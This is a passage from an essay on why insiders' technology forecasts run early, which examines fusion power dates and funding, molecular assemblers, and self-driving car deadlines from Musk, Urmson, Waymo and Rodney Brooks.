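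The essay's prediction about products has held up better, or at least has not yet failed. Chatbots reached the mass market within months of the essay, but most of their mistakes have minor consequences, so they are more like advertising than medicine. For uses where mistakes have serious consequences, a delay of five to ten years from a 2022 prototype would end between 2027 and 2032.

Specialists do allow for such delays when asked. In the eighth Japanese survey, NISTEP asked them when a technology would work and when people could use it. For more than 70% of the life-science topics, they put the second date at least ten years after the first. For example, they expected a method for turning ordinary body cells back into stem cells to work around 2015 but not to be in use until 2029. At least some of the confusion between prototype and product may therefore come from asking specialists for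 only one date.

### Those who know the weak points

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie reached an apparently opposite conclusion about insiders when he studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, whose accuracy the United States could never test under the conditions of a real war. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argues that the people most confident in a technology are those who rely on knowledge about it without producing that knowledge. The people who produce the knowledge about a missile's accuracy know which assumptions it depends on, and they have doubts. The strongest doubts come from people committed to a rival technology, such as Senator Barry Goldwater, who favoured bombers and questioned the missiles' accuracy when he ran for president in 1964. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, where the people who rely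 on the knowledge sit.

MacKenzie's curve is a sketch that summarises several studies, not a line fitted to measurements. It also concerns whether a technology performs as claimed, while Tichy's finding concerns innovations that did not yet exist. The two may still be compatible, because engineers who run the tests and managers who read the results may both give themselves the top knowledge rating. If many of Tichy's business respondents were managers, they would belong in the trough of MacKenzie's curve, where we would expect extra optimism.

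A forecaster can also be very uncertain and still give an early date. A researcher might give a device an even chance of working by 2032 and a one-in-four chance of not working until after 2060, while the head of the company is sure that it will work in 2035. The researcher is much less certain but has the earlier median date. A journalist who asked each of them for a single year would not learn about the researcher's doubts.

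### Telling the causes apart

The explanations lead to different expectations about what people say in private and about who gives the earliest dates.

| Cause | Private and public forecasts | Researchers and executives |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists join the field | equally early | earliest among people who joined because they expected success, including founders |
| Early dates bring money and attention | public ones earlier | executives earlier, because they raise most of the money |
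| Planning fallacy | equally early | whoever plans a project is too early about it, but not about a rival's |
| Desirability bias | equally early | whoever wants the technology more is earlier |
| Prototype mistaken for product | equally early | researchers earlier than executives who have brought products to market |
| Certainty trough | researchers' doubts may come out only in private | executives more certain, but not necessarily earlier |

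The pursuit of money and attention is the only explanation that clearly predicts the same person will give an earlier date in public than in private. The gap between public statements and surveys on AI can't test this prediction, because it compares different people. Separating exaggeration from sincere belief would require private and public forecasts from the same people about the same precisely defined event.

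Tichy's comparison of business with universities is some evidence against mistaking a prototype for a product as the main cause of optimism. If it were, people in business should have been more cautious, since they deal with customers and production, but they were more optimistic. Their optimism fits the financial motive, the certainty trough, or a tendency for optimists to choose business over academic work, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

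## Fusion power and molecular nanotechnology

People who argue that insiders predict breakthroughs too early often cite fusion power and molecular nanotechnology. Both are famous partly because they are late, so they can't show how often insiders are wrong. Turchi (2022) recalls in *Fusion power's future* that people used to joke that electric rocket propulsion, like fusion, was thirty years away and always would be. Hundreds of spacecraft now use it, so it no longer serves as an example of a failed promise.

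Case histories are more useful for explaining why forecasts missed their dates than for counting how many did. Fusion has an unusually full record of dated forecasts and government spending, which makes it possible to test the physicists' main excuse, that they received too little funding.

### What the physicists predicted

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees and stay dense enough for long enough to react. Researchers either hold it in a magnetic field, most often in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak, or crush a small pellet of it with lasers. The first major milestone is scientific breakeven, when the reactions release as much energy as the researchers put into the fuel. The next milestones are a demonstration plant that generates electricity and a commercial plant that can compete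 with other power sources. Forecasts often sound alike but refer to different milestones.

| Forecaster | Year | What they expected | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homi Bhabha, head of India's atomic programme | 1955 | a method of releasing fusion energy under control | by 1975 |
| Amasa Bishop, head of the US fusion programme | late 1950s | a full-scale device producing power | late 1960s to late 1970s |
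| Edward Teller, US nuclear physicist | 1958 | economic use, perhaps not in the 20th century | after 2000 |
| David Rose, MIT | 1968 | fusion on the power grid | about 1993 to 2003 |
| Richard Post, Livermore laboratory | 1971 | first applications, then wide use | 1980s, then 1990 |
| US Department of Energy officials | 1979 | significant commercial power | 2025 to 2050 |

Temming reports in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* that Rose thought full-scale development could begin within five years and that reaching the grid might take another 20 to 30. Even by the late end of his range, fusion power is now 23 years overdue. In *Fusion*, Post (1971) called himself an optimist and pointed out that no decisive experiment had yet proved fusion feasible. Wide use is now 36 years overdue by his estimate.

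Bhabha's forecast is harder to score because he predicted a method rather than a power station. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) reports that by the mid-1990s large tokamaks had produced over ten million watts of fusion power for a few seconds. If that counts, Bhabha was about twenty years too early. If he meant a process that yields more energy than goes into the fuel, he was 47 years too early. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), which operates a giant laser in California, did not announce this until December 2022, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* (2026).

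Bhabha's forecast was also not typical of the field. Scientific American described it in October 1955 as one of the major surprises of the conference where he made it. *Fusion history beyond the fiascos* (Jacquinot, 2009) contrasts it with the caution of Teller and other scientific leaders at the next conference, in 1958. According to Modern Power Systems, reporters there asked Bhabha how long fusion would take now, and he answered "twenty minus two". He was keeping to his original date rather than always saying "twenty years", as some forecasters do.

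But Bhabha was not alone. GAO's *Fusion* (1979), a review by the US Congress's auditors, describes 1950s predictions that a demonstration reactor would be running within ten years. According to Arnoux's *When fusion was almost there* (2014), Bishop hoped that with ingenuity, hard work and some luck, there would be a power-producing device "within the next decade or two".

Arnoux also describes General Electric's fusion demonstrations at the 1964 New York World's Fair, which took place every few minutes with a flash and a loud bang. Many visitors left believing that fusion electricity was close, but a year later the company reviewed its research and concluded that an economically successful fusion power station was unlikely in the foreseeable future. This shows that a company can promote a technology that its own staff doubt, but it isn't a case of one forecaster giving two different dates,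 because the show gave no date.

### As far away as the programme is old

Turchi remembers a different pattern from the one in the joke. He says the reactor was ten years away when fusion programmes were ten years old, twenty years away when they were twenty years old, and so on. The official US dates roughly follow this pattern. The programme began in 1951, and its early supporters promised a demonstration reactor in ten years. In 1976, when the programme was 25 years old, the main official plan put the reactor 22 years away. In 1990, when the programme was 39, an advisory panel put it 35 years away. But a law passed in 1980, when the programme was 29, set a target only twenty years ahead.

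In this pattern, each year that passes moves the predicted date two years later. The date therefore recedes faster than one that stays a constant distance away, which can itself be consistent with well-calibrated forecasts. The pattern could still be a sensible response to ignorance. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a search has lasted *t* years, and assumes that the chance of it lasting until it is *x* years old is *t*/*x*. The chance that it lasts until 2*t* is then one half, so the forecaster's median estimate is that it will take another *t* years. But this would be an embarrassing defence for fusion physicists, because it would mean that their knowledge of plasma had not informed their predictions.

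### Did the money ever come?

The usual defence of the physicists is that their dates assumed funding that governments never provided. The best evidence for this is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), in which ERDA, the US energy research agency of the time, set out five levels of effort, each with its own date for a demonstration reactor. Costs cover the period from 1978 until the reactor starts, in billions of 1978 dollars.

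| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| I. Steady research | possibly never | not given |
| II. Moderate growth | about 2005 | 16.2 |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV. Accelerated | early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| V. Maximum effort | about 1990 | 20.1 |

Going slowly would have reduced the annual cost but not the total, because the laboratories would have had to operate for longer. In fiscal year 1982, level III required $755 million and level II $403 million, both in 1978 dollars. The government asked Congress for $460 million that year, according to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000). After four years of high inflation, that was worth less than level II required.

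Funding then fell further behind. A 1980 law aimed for a demonstration reactor by 2000, but Congress did not provide the money the law authorised. In 1990 an advisory panel recommended a target of 2025, assuming the yearly budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. The 1996 budget was $244 million. Dean thinks that if the government had built the experimental reactor the panel wanted, its fuel would probably have ignited by 2004. He has a stake in the argument, since he chaired the committee that planned the 1976 programme.

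In a popular version of this defence, the United States chose the option called "fusion never". A plasma physicist argues this in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), claiming that actual funding was lower than even that option required. ERDA said only that, at a steady level of research, a practical system "might never be built".

The plan's dates depended on experimental results as well as money. With effort held at level III, ERDA expected a tokamak demonstration reactor in 1995 if experiments went well, in 1998 if results were fair, and in 2005 if they were disappointing. If the physics turned out badly, it planned to reassess the programme and gave no date.

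The funding defence also fails for many of the earlier forecasts. Post made his dates depend on a growing budget, and the budget did grow. He put US spending at about $30 million a year in 1971. By GAO's figures, the government spent about $75 million on fusion in 1973 and an estimated $500 million in 1979. It spent nearly one and a half times as much from 1974 to 1979 as in the previous 23 years. Inflation and laser research with military uses accounted for some of this increase, but it was still large. Yet in 1979 officials expected significant commercial power between 2025 and 2050, at least 35 years later than Post had.

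Nearer-term targets also slipped during the same period. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the programme, aimed to show within 10 or 11 years that fusion was scientifically feasible. In 1971 it thought it could do this by 1980 with enough money, and Congress responded by providing more than the government had requested. By 1979 scientists expected breakeven in the mid-1980s. GAO attributed the missed breakeven dates to problems with particular designs, which forced researchers to switch to others.

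Laser fusion was also late, despite generous funding for its value to nuclear weapons research. In 2004, while the National Ignition Facility was under construction, Dean wrote that it aimed to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. It did so in 2022, so the wait was about 18 years instead of about six. This single case shows that generous funding doesn't always prevent delays, but not how late a well-funded tokamak programme would have been.

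Delay may also have reduced funding. Rowberg notes that a congressional committee worried in 1984 about statements that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. He suggests that once Congress realised how long the work would take, it became less willing to pay for it and began to push the programme towards basic science. If so, the cuts were connected to the physicists' earlier forecasts. GAO had already complained that officials' optimistic statements reinforced the belief that fusion would help solve the country's energy problems, a belief that had contributed to the budget increases of the 1970s.

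The dates that ERDA and the 1990 panel gave depended on conditions that were never met, so nobody can say whether they would have been right. Most of the earlier forecasts had no such conditions and were wrong. This difference matters for judging physicists' knowledge, but someone deciding when to build a coal plant needs to know when fusion will arrive under likely government budgets. An expert who says "twenty years, with enough money" hasn't answered the hardest part of that question, which is how much money there will be.

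The outsiders in this history were no more patient than the insiders. In 1976 officials told the congressional committee in charge that, at the pace the government had chosen, a demonstration reactor could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. The committee called the delay unacceptable and ordered them to aim for the late 1990s. Although the committee was giving an instruction rather than a forecast, the officials' dates were still more realistic.

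### A review of 45 publications

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (2023), Takeda, Keeley and Managi made the most ambitious attempt to test the fusion joke. They found 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that mentioned how far away fusion was, and recorded the number of years each gave until a demonstration or commercial plant. They concluded that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking". In their account, fusion was 19.3 years away thirty years before their paper, 28.3 twenty years before, 27.8 ten years before, and 17.8 when they wrote it.

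These four numbers are points on a curve that Takeda and colleagues fitted to the forecasts for demonstration plants, not averages of what scientists said at the time. The number for 1992 is especially weak, because only one of those forecasts dates from before 2000. It is a 1989 statement that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away", which seems to describe an earlier belief. The publication from 1992 forecast a commercial plant, not a demonstration plant, in 40 or 50 years.

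Turning the waits into dates makes the trend look less impressive.

| Year | Wait on the fitted curve | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

Between 2012 and 2022 the expected wait for fusion fell by ten years, so the expected date stayed the same. Takeda and colleagues describe progress as accelerating, and this is an improvement on the previous two decades, when the expected date moved 29 years later.

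They also fitted straight lines, which show the predicted wait shrinking by 2.5 years per decade for demonstration plants and 4.3 for commercial ones. Neither trend is statistically significant (*p* = 0.21 and 0.17). Even if both were real, the expected dates would still have slipped by about 7.5 and 5.7 years per decade. The curves fit better and are statistically significant, but they depend on what the review counted as a forecast.

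### When the joke counts as a forecast

At least 11 of the 46 entries in the review's table (one publication appears twice) are versions of the joke. One 1996 paper mentions the "Fusion is always 50 years away" syndrome, which the table records as a forecast of 50 years. A 2011 book that cites the same saying to dispel it is also recorded as forecasting 50 years. Takeda and colleagues defend this by arguing that authors choose which version of the joke to quote, so the number they choose reflects their own feelings about fusion.

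But the joke has changed over time. The versions in the table put fusion 25 or 30 years away in 1986, 50 years away from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014, and 30 from 2018 to 2021. The fitted curve for commercial plants also rises and then falls, so part of that pattern may only reflect which version of the joke was popular.

Other entries have different problems:

- Dean's paper appears twice, with waits of 70 and 50 years for commercial fusion. It also supplies a forecast of a demonstration plant in 2025, but Dean was reporting the 1990 panel's target and explaining that the money for it never came.
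- Two editions of one book, from 2005 and 2012, both say that a plant could be supplying electricity within 30 years. The review counts them as separate forecasts.
- A 2021 article about companies that hoped to deliver reactors in the 2030s counts as a forecast of 19 years.
- Several entries come from journalists, although the review treats the whole collection as the expectations of scientists.

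The review's main conclusion partly holds despite these problems. If we leave out the jokes about commercial plants, including a 2015 remark that fusion "has been forty years away", and count Dean once, at 50 years, 14 entries remain. On average, commercial fusion was forecast to be 39 years away in the 1990s and just before, 52 years away in 2003–2012, and 22 years away in 2016–2022. The average expected date moved from about 2032 to 2058, then back to 2041. Recent writers seem to expect commercial fusion earlier than those of the 2000s did, though each average is based on only four or five publications, and the most recent of these include companies' own targets.

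Takeda has a professional interest in the answer because he co-founded the company Kyoto Fusioneering. In May 2026 he told Gizmodo that scientists "now" believe fusion is 17.8 years away, but that was the figure for 2022. If the expected date had stayed the same, the wait by 2026 would be about 14 years.

### Scoring the dates that have passed

Nine of the table's entries have a date, or a midpoint between two dates, by the end of 2026. Nobody has a fusion power plant yet, so a careless scorer could report that all nine have failed or soon will.

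| Published | Wording, in brief | Date reached | Fairer verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | always seems 25 or 30 years away | 2011–2016 | joke, not scored |
| 1989 | was 10 or 20 years away | 1999–2009 | seems to report an earlier belief |
| 1989 | 2015 at the earliest, probably 2030 or later | 2015 | correct so far |
| 1991 | a payoff that is 30 years away | 2021 | too early, if it was a forecast at all |
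| 2000 | at least 25 years away | 2025 | correct |
| 2005 | target of 2025 for a demonstration plant | 2025 | missed, but the funding never came |
| 2006 | design of a commercial plant in 20 years | 2026 | concerns a design, not a working plant |
| 2006 | at least 20 years away | 2026 | correct, barring a surprise this year |
| 2016 | commercial electricity probably 10 years away | 2026 | almost certainly too early |

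Someone who wrote in 2000 that fusion was at least 25 years away set a lower limit, and that limit has held. It would be wrong to count this as a failed forecast of 2025. But lower limits are easy to get right, since a person who says "at least one year" will rarely be wrong, so these three entries don't show much skill.

Only the 2016 entry is a clear forecast of a working plant that has missed its date, or very nearly has. The review therefore provides little evidence of how accurate physicists have been. It starts in 1985, after Bhabha, Bishop and Post had made their boldest forecasts, and most of its later forecasts are for dates that have not yet arrived.

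### The companies' deadlines

Private companies now give the most ambitious dates. Takeda and colleagues cite a 2022 industry survey in which three out of four companies expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. Carlos Romero Talamás, the founder of one fusion company, wrote in Gizmodo that there were more than 50 fusion companies by May 2026 and that most had not existed ten years earlier.

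The physicist in Astral Codex Ten's review compared several companies' targets with his own probabilities. He counted a machine as achieving fusion if it released more than five times the energy put into the fuel, either continuously or in pulses at least once a second. Selling fusion power would also count.

| Company | Its target, as of 2022 | The physicist's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | finish its SPARC tokamak in 2025, achieve fusion by 2028 | 30% by 2025, 70% by 2030 |
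| Tokamak Energy | 2030 | 10% by 2030, 30% by 2035 |
| Type One Energy | 2031 | 50% by 2035, 70% by 2040 |
| Renaissance Fusion | 2032 | 50% by 2035, 70% by 2040 |

He was an insider to fusion but not, as far as he said, to these companies, and he thought that most of them would probably be late. He still put the chance of someone achieving fusion by 2035 at 80%. If the projects were independent, his separate estimates would imply a much higher figure. He gave SPARC 70% by 2030, ITER (the large international tokamak under construction in France) 50% by 2035, Type One and Renaissance 50% each, and Tokamak Energy and the laser company Marvel Fusion 30% each. The chance that all six would fail is

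0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.02,

which leaves a 98% chance of at least one success. His 80% makes sense if the projects share risks, such as a problem with tokamaks that would stop several of them at once. The same caution applies to outsiders who are reassured by the number of companies, because fifty attempts that depend on the same unproven assumptions can all fail together.

SPARC evidently did not achieve fusion by 2025. In May 2026 Tammy Ma, who leads fusion energy work at the laboratory that runs NIF, told Gizmodo that no other facility had come close to NIF's energy gain. Romero Talamás expected magnetic machines to pass breakeven "in the next few years", which implies that none had yet. This doesn't count much against the physicist, who gave SPARC only a 30% chance of achieving fusion by 2025. The company still has until 2028 to meet its goal of fusion.

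In 2014 the aerospace company Lockheed Martin announced that it could build a prototype of a truck-sized fusion plant in five years. It missed that deadline. By 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten, it had not published evidence of even producing a fully ionised plasma, the hot gas of charged particles that fusion requires. The American company Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, so that forecast can't be judged yet.

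These deadlines will be a better test of the funding defence. Romero Talamás blames past delays on governments that never spent enough, but says that private capital now pays for most of the work, at least in Western countries, and is growing every year. His explanation will look stronger if the companies meet their dates, and much weaker if they have the money and are still ten or twenty years late.

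Turchi suggests that fusion has also been delayed because a useful experiment can be so large and expensive that researchers get few attempts. Electric rockets, by contrast, improved through frequent, quick tests. Companies with smaller fusion machines may therefore learn faster, even if the first dates they predict are wrong. Turchi has an interest in this conclusion because he works for a company developing compact fusion systems.

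The general public may be even more optimistic than the companies. Takeda asked 4,000 people in Japan when fusion would first generate electricity, and the most common answer, given by about 27%, was within ten years. Outsiders who have heard only the companies' announcements don't provide an independent check on those announcements.

### Molecular assemblers

Physicists knew from the start that fusion worked, because it powers the stars and the hydrogen bomb, but they didn't know when anyone could control it cheaply. In molecular nanotechnology, experts disagreed about whether the central machine was possible at all.

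The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized molecular nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed a molecular assembler, a programmable molecular-scale machine that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where its designer wanted. By repeating this process, an assembler could build large objects with almost every atom in its intended place. Ordinary chemistry, by contrast, mostly relies on molecules meeting at random in a liquid or gas.

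One such machine would work far too slowly to make anything large, so Drexler's argument depended on assemblers that could also copy themselves. If each one took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, a single assembler would become about 69 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Supporters therefore expected sudden, sweeping change once the first assembler worked. This calculation doesn't help predict when that would happen, because the first assembler would have to be built without using others.

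The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule. In a 2001 article in Scientific American he raised two objections. First, controlling a chemical reaction means controlling many atoms around the reaction site, where there isn't room for all the mechanical "fingers" this would need. Second, the fingers would also have to be made of atoms, and some of the atoms they moved would stick to them. Smalley concluded that assemblers of this kind would never exist.

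Drexler replied that his design needed no such fingers. It would bring whole reactive molecules together, and ordinary chemical forces would make them react. He pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by following genetic instructions, as proof that molecular machines can assemble complicated products. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can make only certain kinds of material. He argued that a machine that copied them would share their limits, while one that worked without water would need a chemistry nobody had demonstrated. Drexler argued that mechanical positioning would supply that chemistry, and the two did not reach agreement.

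The ribosome makes it hard to claim that all molecular assembly is impossible, but it doesn't show that a machine could build the hard, dry structures Drexler had in mind. Smalley's objections were strongest against a machine that handled atoms one at a time, which Drexler said he had never proposed. A working example of the chemistry, on a scale that could lead to a factory, would have settled the matter.

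It is also unclear which of them was the insider. Drexler had studied assemblers more closely than almost anyone, but mainly through theory and calculation. Smalley made and handled real molecules, but he wasn't trying to build an assembler. A rule that discounts insiders' predictions would discount Drexler's if the field was assembler design and Smalley's if it was chemistry.

Another reason Smalley's prediction is hard to score is that it can't be proved right, however many years pass without an assembler, though building one would prove it wrong. Dated forecasts of an assembler, like those of AGI, can so far only be shown to have been too early, because neither has been built.

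The meaning of "nanotechnology" has also changed. Drexler's readers used it to mean assemblers and what they might build. The US government, which launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, used it to mean work on structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). This broader meaning includes stain-resistant coatings, particles in sunscreen and parts of computer chips, none of which requires an assembler.

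Suppose someone in 1995 predicted that nanotechnology would be a large industry by 2015. The forecast succeeded under the broader meaning of the word, but failed completely if the forecaster meant products made by assemblers. Counting sunscreen as a success credits Drexler's supporters with something they didn't predict, while counting every nanotechnology forecast as a failure penalises chemists who predicted new materials. Nobody can score such a forecast fairly unless the original text shows which products the forecaster had in mind.

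## Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars allow a better test of the dates insiders predicted than fusion power plants or molecular assemblers, which nobody has built and whose delays are still growing. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, so we can measure how late some versions of the technology were.

### Levels and events

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5. At levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering or speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At level 4, nobody has to take over, though the car may work only in certain areas or weather. Level 5 removes those limits.

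The levels describe what a car can do, regardless of how many people can use one. A single car on one street and a nationwide taxi service could both be level 4, so someone who predicted "self-driving cars by 2020" might have meant any of several events.

| Event | When it happened |
|---|---|
| Cars with nobody inside on public roads | late 2017, near Phoenix |
| Anyone in one area can hail a car with no driver in it | October 2020, in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb |
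| A similar service in a major city | by the end of 2024, in San Francisco |
| Service in ten US cities | by March 2026 |
| Driving anywhere in any weather | not yet |

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, was responsible for all four events that have happened. Most of these dates come from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has scored forecasts about self-driving cars every January since 2019. Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that no company yet claims level 5. He also doubts that Waymo has fully reached level 4, because its cars sometimes rely on advice from people in a remote centre.

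### The deadlines

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, and Chris Urmson, who led Google's project before founding the self-driving company Aurora, repeatedly gave dates for the arrival of self-driving cars. The table draws on Brooks's 2019 post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, which quotes The Ringer's history of Musk's forecasts, and on interviews with Urmson that a reader quoted below the post. Musk's last two forecasts in the table and the outcome of his 2019 forecast come from Brooks (2021), *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*.

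| Forecaster | Said in | Forecast | Deadline | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2015 | Teslas with "complete autonomy" | 2017 | at least 9 |
| Musk | 2016 | a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | at least 2 (not done by May 2019) |
| Musk | 2017 | people can safely sleep in their Teslas | about 2019 | at least 7 |
| Musk | April 2019 | a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | at least 6 (there were none) |
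| Musk | July 2020 | level 5 | 2020 | at least 6 |
| Musk | December 2020 | full autonomy | 2021 | at least 5 |
| Urmson | before 2019 | driverless cars so common that his son needs no licence | 2020 | at least 6 |
| Urmson | March 2018 | tens of thousands of driverless vehicles | 2020 or 2021 | at least 4 |
| Urmson | March 2019 | tens of thousands of driverless vehicles | 2024 | at least 1 |
| Urmson | April 2019 | small-scale deployments | 2024 | not late (2020) |

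Musk's forecasts show the constant-distance pattern more clearly than the AI forecasts do. From 2015 to 2020, he always predicted that full autonomy was at most about two years away. He stated these dates too confidently for anyone to defend them as 50-50 guesses that happened to be wrong.

Urmson's record is mixed. His hope about his son's licence was not a formal forecast, and in 2018 he was describing a schedule that Aurora's partners wanted. In April 2019 he said that small-scale deployments would come within five years and that driverless cars would then phase in over 30 to 50 years. The small-scale deployments came in about eighteen months. Brooks took the longer prediction to mean that level 5 was 30 to 50 years away, and argued that AGI must be at least as distant, since a machine with human-level abilities should be able to drive. But Urmson was describing a gradual spread, and he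 doesn't mention level 5 in any of the quoted remarks.

Brooks also tracks a larger set of forecasts, which he took from a web page listing executives' predictions in March 2017. By January 2021 he counted 21 forecasts, 12 of which had passed their dates without coming true. In January 2026 he counted 20, and wrote that none of the 18 then due had come true, even late. The page listed the forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, so they were not chosen for having failed. But it leaves out executives who declined to name a date, and the 18 forecasts are not independent tests because they were made during the same burst of enthusiasm.

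### How late were they?

The next table compares four common deadlines with four of the events. It shows how many years after the deadline each event came, and a minus sign means the event came early.

| Deadline | Public rides in one suburb (2020) | In a major city (2024) | In ten cities (2026) | Anywhere, any weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | 7 | 9 | at least 9 |
| 2019 | 1 | 5 | 7 | at least 7 |
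| 2020 | 0 | 4 | 6 | at least 6 |
| 2021 | −1 | 3 | 5 | at least 5 |

A forecast of "driverless cars by 2020" could therefore be exactly right or at least six years too early, depending on the column. Scorers should use the column that matches what the forecaster predicted. Musk predicted cars that could drive anywhere without anyone paying attention, so his forecasts belong in the last column. They were also about Tesla, so Waymo's success doesn't make them right. A 2016 forecast of a public driverless taxi service in an American suburb by 2020 would have been right, but such a modest forecast would have attracted little notice.

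How accurate a prediction looks also depends on when it is scored. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* suggested that sceptics might feel vindicated because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, had suspended its service in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors closed it in December 2024. By then Waymo was running a service in San Francisco that Brooks himself said looked and felt like an ordinary taxi service.

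### Driverless service in late 2026

On September 1, 2026, Waymo began opening its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Compton (2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) puts the total at 14 cities, while Herger (2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*) counts 13 metropolitan areas. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas, according to Lambert (2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

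Waymo does not publish its exact fleet size, but filings with the US road-safety regulator in December 2025 suggest it had about 3,000 robotaxis, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. In March 2026 the company reported 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024. Even at that rate, its rides over a year would equal about 0.2% of Uber's 13.5 billion trips in 2025.

The best recent figures on safety come from California, where companies have to report to the state's utilities regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives these totals for July to September 2026:

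| Measure | Waymo in California |
|---|---|
| Driverless rides | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no passenger | 47.9% |
| Collisions | 201, or 6.0 per million miles |
| Stops for remote assistance | 161,824, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles |

The collision rate was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published it. It is hard to compare with the rate for human drivers because it includes even minor scrapes, which people seldom report.

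Waymo's service still has serious problems. It stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and did not resume until the end of July. Federal agencies have also investigated how its cars behave around school buses.

Waymo's competitors are far behind. At the start of 2026, Amazon's Zoox offered free rides to approved users in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla began a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front of each. In October Musk said the fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year, but by November the plan was only to double it. He also wanted to expand to six more cities by the end of 2025 and reached none of them.

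Waymo's recent targets have been much more reliable. It promised to add Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did so. It then promised five more cities in 2026, had opened in all five by March, and later opened in others. Insiders made these forecasts too, but they were predicting the expansion of a product that already worked, and if they were wrong at all, they were too cautious.

### From a perfect demonstration to an empty driver's seat

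In 1987 a team led by Ernst Dickmanns in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour, with people inside who kept their hands off the controls. The public could first hail a car with no driver in 2020, 33 years later.

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, thought self-driving technology was very close after an early Waymo car gave him a perfect drive around Palo Alto around 2014. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he calls the remaining work a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% the third, and each nine takes about as much work as the one before. He estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

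Suppose a car fails about once every 100 miles. About 90% of ten-mile rides would go perfectly, so an investor who took one ride would probably see nothing wrong. If the company needs no more than one failure every 100,000 miles before it removes the safety driver, it has to cut the failure rate a thousandfold, which means adding three nines of reliability. At Tesla's pace, that would take five to seven and a half years.

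Good demonstrations are weak evidence because dangerous failures are rare. If a car fails on average once every *N* miles, the chance that it drives *n* miles without failing is about

e^(−*n*/*N*).

A car that fails on average once every *N* miles has about a 5% chance of driving 3*N* miles without a failure. To be 95% confident that a car fails less than once in a million miles, a company therefore has to drive it about three million miles without a failure. Twenty perfect ten-mile rides add up to 200 miles, which is too few to rule out a failure every 70 miles with the same confidence. A major software change may also make some of the earlier miles irrelevant.

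Most of a self-driving car's mistakes come from situations that are each rare but together common. Brooks saw one outside his house in San Francisco in November 2025. A delivery truck was unloading on a steep, narrow street, with a nine-foot load sticking out beside it. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and Brooks stood in its way each time. A human driver would have seen that the truck was not going to move and turned round. In 2021 he had blamed the industry's delays on situations like this, some of which he considered fairly ordinary in city driving.

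A safety driver can usually correct such a mistake by intervening briefly. Waymo removed the driver before its cars could handle every rare situation. The cars can stop and request help from a remote worker, who may tell them which way to go. This makes the engineering problem easier, because a car has to detect that it needs help but doesn't always have to work out what to do next.

The arrangement works less well when many cars have the same problem at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a person to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day and sent requests faster than staff could answer them, so stationary cars blocked intersections.

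The Chandler service began about six years after Karpathy's perfect drive, and the San Francisco service about ten years after. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate that a prototype often takes five or ten years to become a product.

### Brooks's predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions to counter what he considered hype, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. The table shows his main predictions about driverless taxis.

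| Milestone | No earlier than | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted service in a major US city, with marked stops | 2022 | Phoenix suburb in 2020, San Francisco by 2023 |
| Wider service in ten major cities | 2025 | ten cities by March 2026 |
| Service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 13 or 14 cities in September 2026 |
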